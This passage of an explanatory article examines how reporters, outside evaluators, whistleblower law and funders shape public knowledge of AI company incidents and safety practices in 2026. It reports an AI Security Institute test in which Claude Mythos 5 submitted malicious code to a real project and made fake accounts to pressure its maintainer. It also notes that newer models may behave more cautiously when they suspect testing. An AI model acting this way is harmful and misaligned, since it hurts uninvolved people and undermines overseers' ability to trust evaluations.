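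Bonta called that attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The comparison is misleading because, according to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has been open about its own. No court has ruled on the allegations.

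Reporters can quote Bonta's public complaint freely, but he wrote it to win a case. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in October, and a company whose answers appear in a lawsuit a month later may volunteer less next time.

### What outside evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a similar commitment. Both companies had privately been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Reuters first reported this in mid-October, and a few days later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced terms that gave up much of that control. A person familiar with the talks said the company had recently become more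 open. The bad publicity may have contributed to the change, or the terms may already have been settled.

Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic decided in advance which categories of information it can remove, and METR may publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Some other evaluators work under much tighter terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

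OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces many of the terms, and Transluce describes its own terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and company | What it can publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices | Passages in narrow categories agreed beforehand |
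| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Confidential information, including the evidence for a finding, but not just because the finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Findings on misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good answers | Confidential information |
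| Transluce at OpenAI | A report on how good the company's own alignment tests are | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and every result about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Lessons from the work as it goes on, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Few details announced |

Of these five arrangements, only METR's at Anthropic clearly covers incidents and the company's conduct. METR had proposed a similar study for OpenAI, using the Hugging Face attack as its example, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower.

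Transluce cannot publish results about internal models. This restriction would matter a great deal in an incident like July's, which mostly involved an internal model. If Transluce found a serious problem with one, it could tell the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that receives the full report, but it could not tell the public.

The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allow the company to ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had asked in September for time to fix problems before anyone published them. A delay makes sense if the finding is a security hole, but much less if the finding is that managers ignored a warning.

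Apollo differs most clearly from a reporter in its rules about talking to staff. It cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards exist yet for this kind of work. Asking for confirmation is a reasonable check against rumour, but an employee who has noticed something embarrassing is unlikely to report it to assessors who must first tell the employer.

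Apollo got the right to explain publicly how the terms limit its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". This right led to news coverage within three weeks. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

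Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the training in question was OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, that Apollo could ask for more access, and that he was disappointed to see public pressure while talks continued. Neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell who is right. But they do know about the dispute, which they might not have learned from a finished report with a paragraph on limitations.

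AI companies have more power over evaluators through access than through money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and equipment. But evaluators can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access, and a developer that dislikes a report can choose a different evaluator next time.

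### Evidence that only the evaluator has seen

On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. METR described the company's risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

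METR had also seen examples, missing from the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Reporters can quote this judgement, but they cannot test it because METR could not show readers the examples.

British reporters were worse off after Windscale, when they had a White Paper but no independent reader of the report behind it. METR has also tried to show where its judgements depend on private material. For an earlier review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed the redactions on several criteria, including their scope and the reasons Anthropic gave for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public text. The companies had more control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*,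 a joint study of several developers. METR first wrote private reports for them, and they approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

A government tester can publish without asking a company's permission, even about its own mistakes. During a test in July by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute disclosed the incident in August and published a longer report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), in October.

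The institute then replayed the situation to find out why the model had done this. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may be because they act more cautiously when they think they are being tested.

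Anthropic published its own assessment, which called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Reporters could therefore compare the tester's account with the developer's, as they had compared Hugging Face's with OpenAI's. The institute itself said that no harm resulted, and it had an interest in saying so. But it had also volunteered that it ran the test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, which made its precautions look poor.

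### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes both accounts, along with OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

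Both sides could be partly right. Someone whose job is to brief an outside evaluator can break a confidentiality rule while doing it, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. To decide between the accounts, a reporter would need the rule, the messages and some idea of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches, none of which is public.

Mowshowitz writes that all three had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack. Their colleagues could conclude that contact with outsiders had become risky without knowing who was right. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, an effect that is hard to measure.

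The dismissals also gave reporters three well-informed critics who now speak under their own names. When OpenAI announced its assessors in November, all three objected that the terms made it easy for the company to hide things. Balesni recalled watching auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access during his last week, and asking colleagues why they had to when Altman had already promised that access. Former employees' knowledge goes out of date, though, so they can explain how OpenAI handled the July attack much better than what it is doing with its next model.

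### Does whistleblower law cover the press?

SB 53 protects AI company employees from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers only disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

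SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators. On Korbak's account, the law probably would not protect the conduct that got him fired, even though the purpose of outside evaluation is to tell somebody independent what the company knows. California's general whistleblower law also covers reports to government agencies and managers, but not to newspapers. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, listed regulators and members of Congress, but not reporters.

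An American employee who wants the public to know about an accident is safer telling the attorney general than telling a reporter. The facts may come out later, as they did in Bonta's complaint, but that could take months, and the attorney general decides what to include. If the employee had worked on the government's classified tests, state law would not protect them from a federal charge.

European law goes further. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It can protect someone who goes to the press after reporting a breach to the authorities and getting no proper response, usually within three months. It also protects someone who goes straight to the press if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent or manifest danger, or that the authorities would probably retaliate or do nothing. Britain, where Google DeepMind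 has its headquarters, allows disclosure to the press under narrower conditions. These rules would help an engineer in Paris or London, but probably not one in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

Contracts can keep people from talking to reporters even when no secrecy law applies. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat soon afterwards and released former staff from the promise. Vox's reporting made former staff freer to speak to the press, but it depended on people willing to show Vox the documents.

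### Who pays for AI reporting?

OpenAI's August report is long and technical, and few newspapers employ a reporter who could find the gaps in it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, tries to fill this shortage by funding journalism fellows to cover AI at established news organisations. NBC News took one of the fellows, and OpenAI complained to the network about the arrangement.

OpenAI had a fair point about conflicts of interest. Tarbell's funders have included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, and Coefficient Giving, a foundation that spends heavily on reducing the dangers of AI. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune finances Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Another funder, the Omidyar Network, has long supported limits on the power of technology companies. Stories about AI accidents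 help these funders' causes, though they may all sincerely want better journalism too.

Tarbell says its funders have no say in what fellows write. Editors at the host newsroom assign and check fellows' stories, as they do for other staff. These safeguards should stop a donor from ordering or killing a story. They are less able to correct a bias in the choice of subject, because a newsroom with a free AI reporter will publish more about AI, and people who worry about AI's dangers may be more likely to apply. The simplest remedy is a note under the article naming who paid the reporter, so that readers can take the funding into account.

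A company can complain about a reporting fellow's funding without identifying an error in any story. This makes such complaints useful for pressuring the fellow's employer, which is one way reporting stops. Even if every article was accurate, an editor who gets a complaint has to consider whether the fellow is worth the trouble. Without the fellow, the newsroom often has no specialist at all, since a local station or a shrinking newspaper can't easily pay for one itself.

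AI companies fund journalism too. In 2023, OpenAI gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, and it later paid for Axios to expand into more cities. It has also signed licensing deals with the Associated Press, the Financial Times, The Washington Post, Vox Media and News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal. The Journal valued the News Corp deal at more than $250 million over five years. These agreements let OpenAI use the publishers' articles in its products, and some also give the publishers access to its technology.

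So far there is little sign that the money has bought friendlier coverage of the July attack. The Journal, the Financial Times and Axios published some of the reporting most awkward for OpenAI. Vox Media announced its deal in the same month Vox exposed the exit agreements.

That evidence covers only the stories that ran. A licensing deal could also influence a publisher's less visible decisions, such as whether to hire a second AI reporter or fight a subpoena. Outsiders rarely see the contracts. A publisher hoping to renew a deal probably has more reason to avoid a quarrel than one that has just signed.

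Some outlets have an interest on the other side. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles without permission, and in 2025 it licensed its work to Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves many of the researchers who will assess it and decides which employees they can meet. It ends by disclosing that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Readers can easily check its criticisms against the terms that Apollo and Transluce published, so they do not have to rely on the magazine's neutrality.
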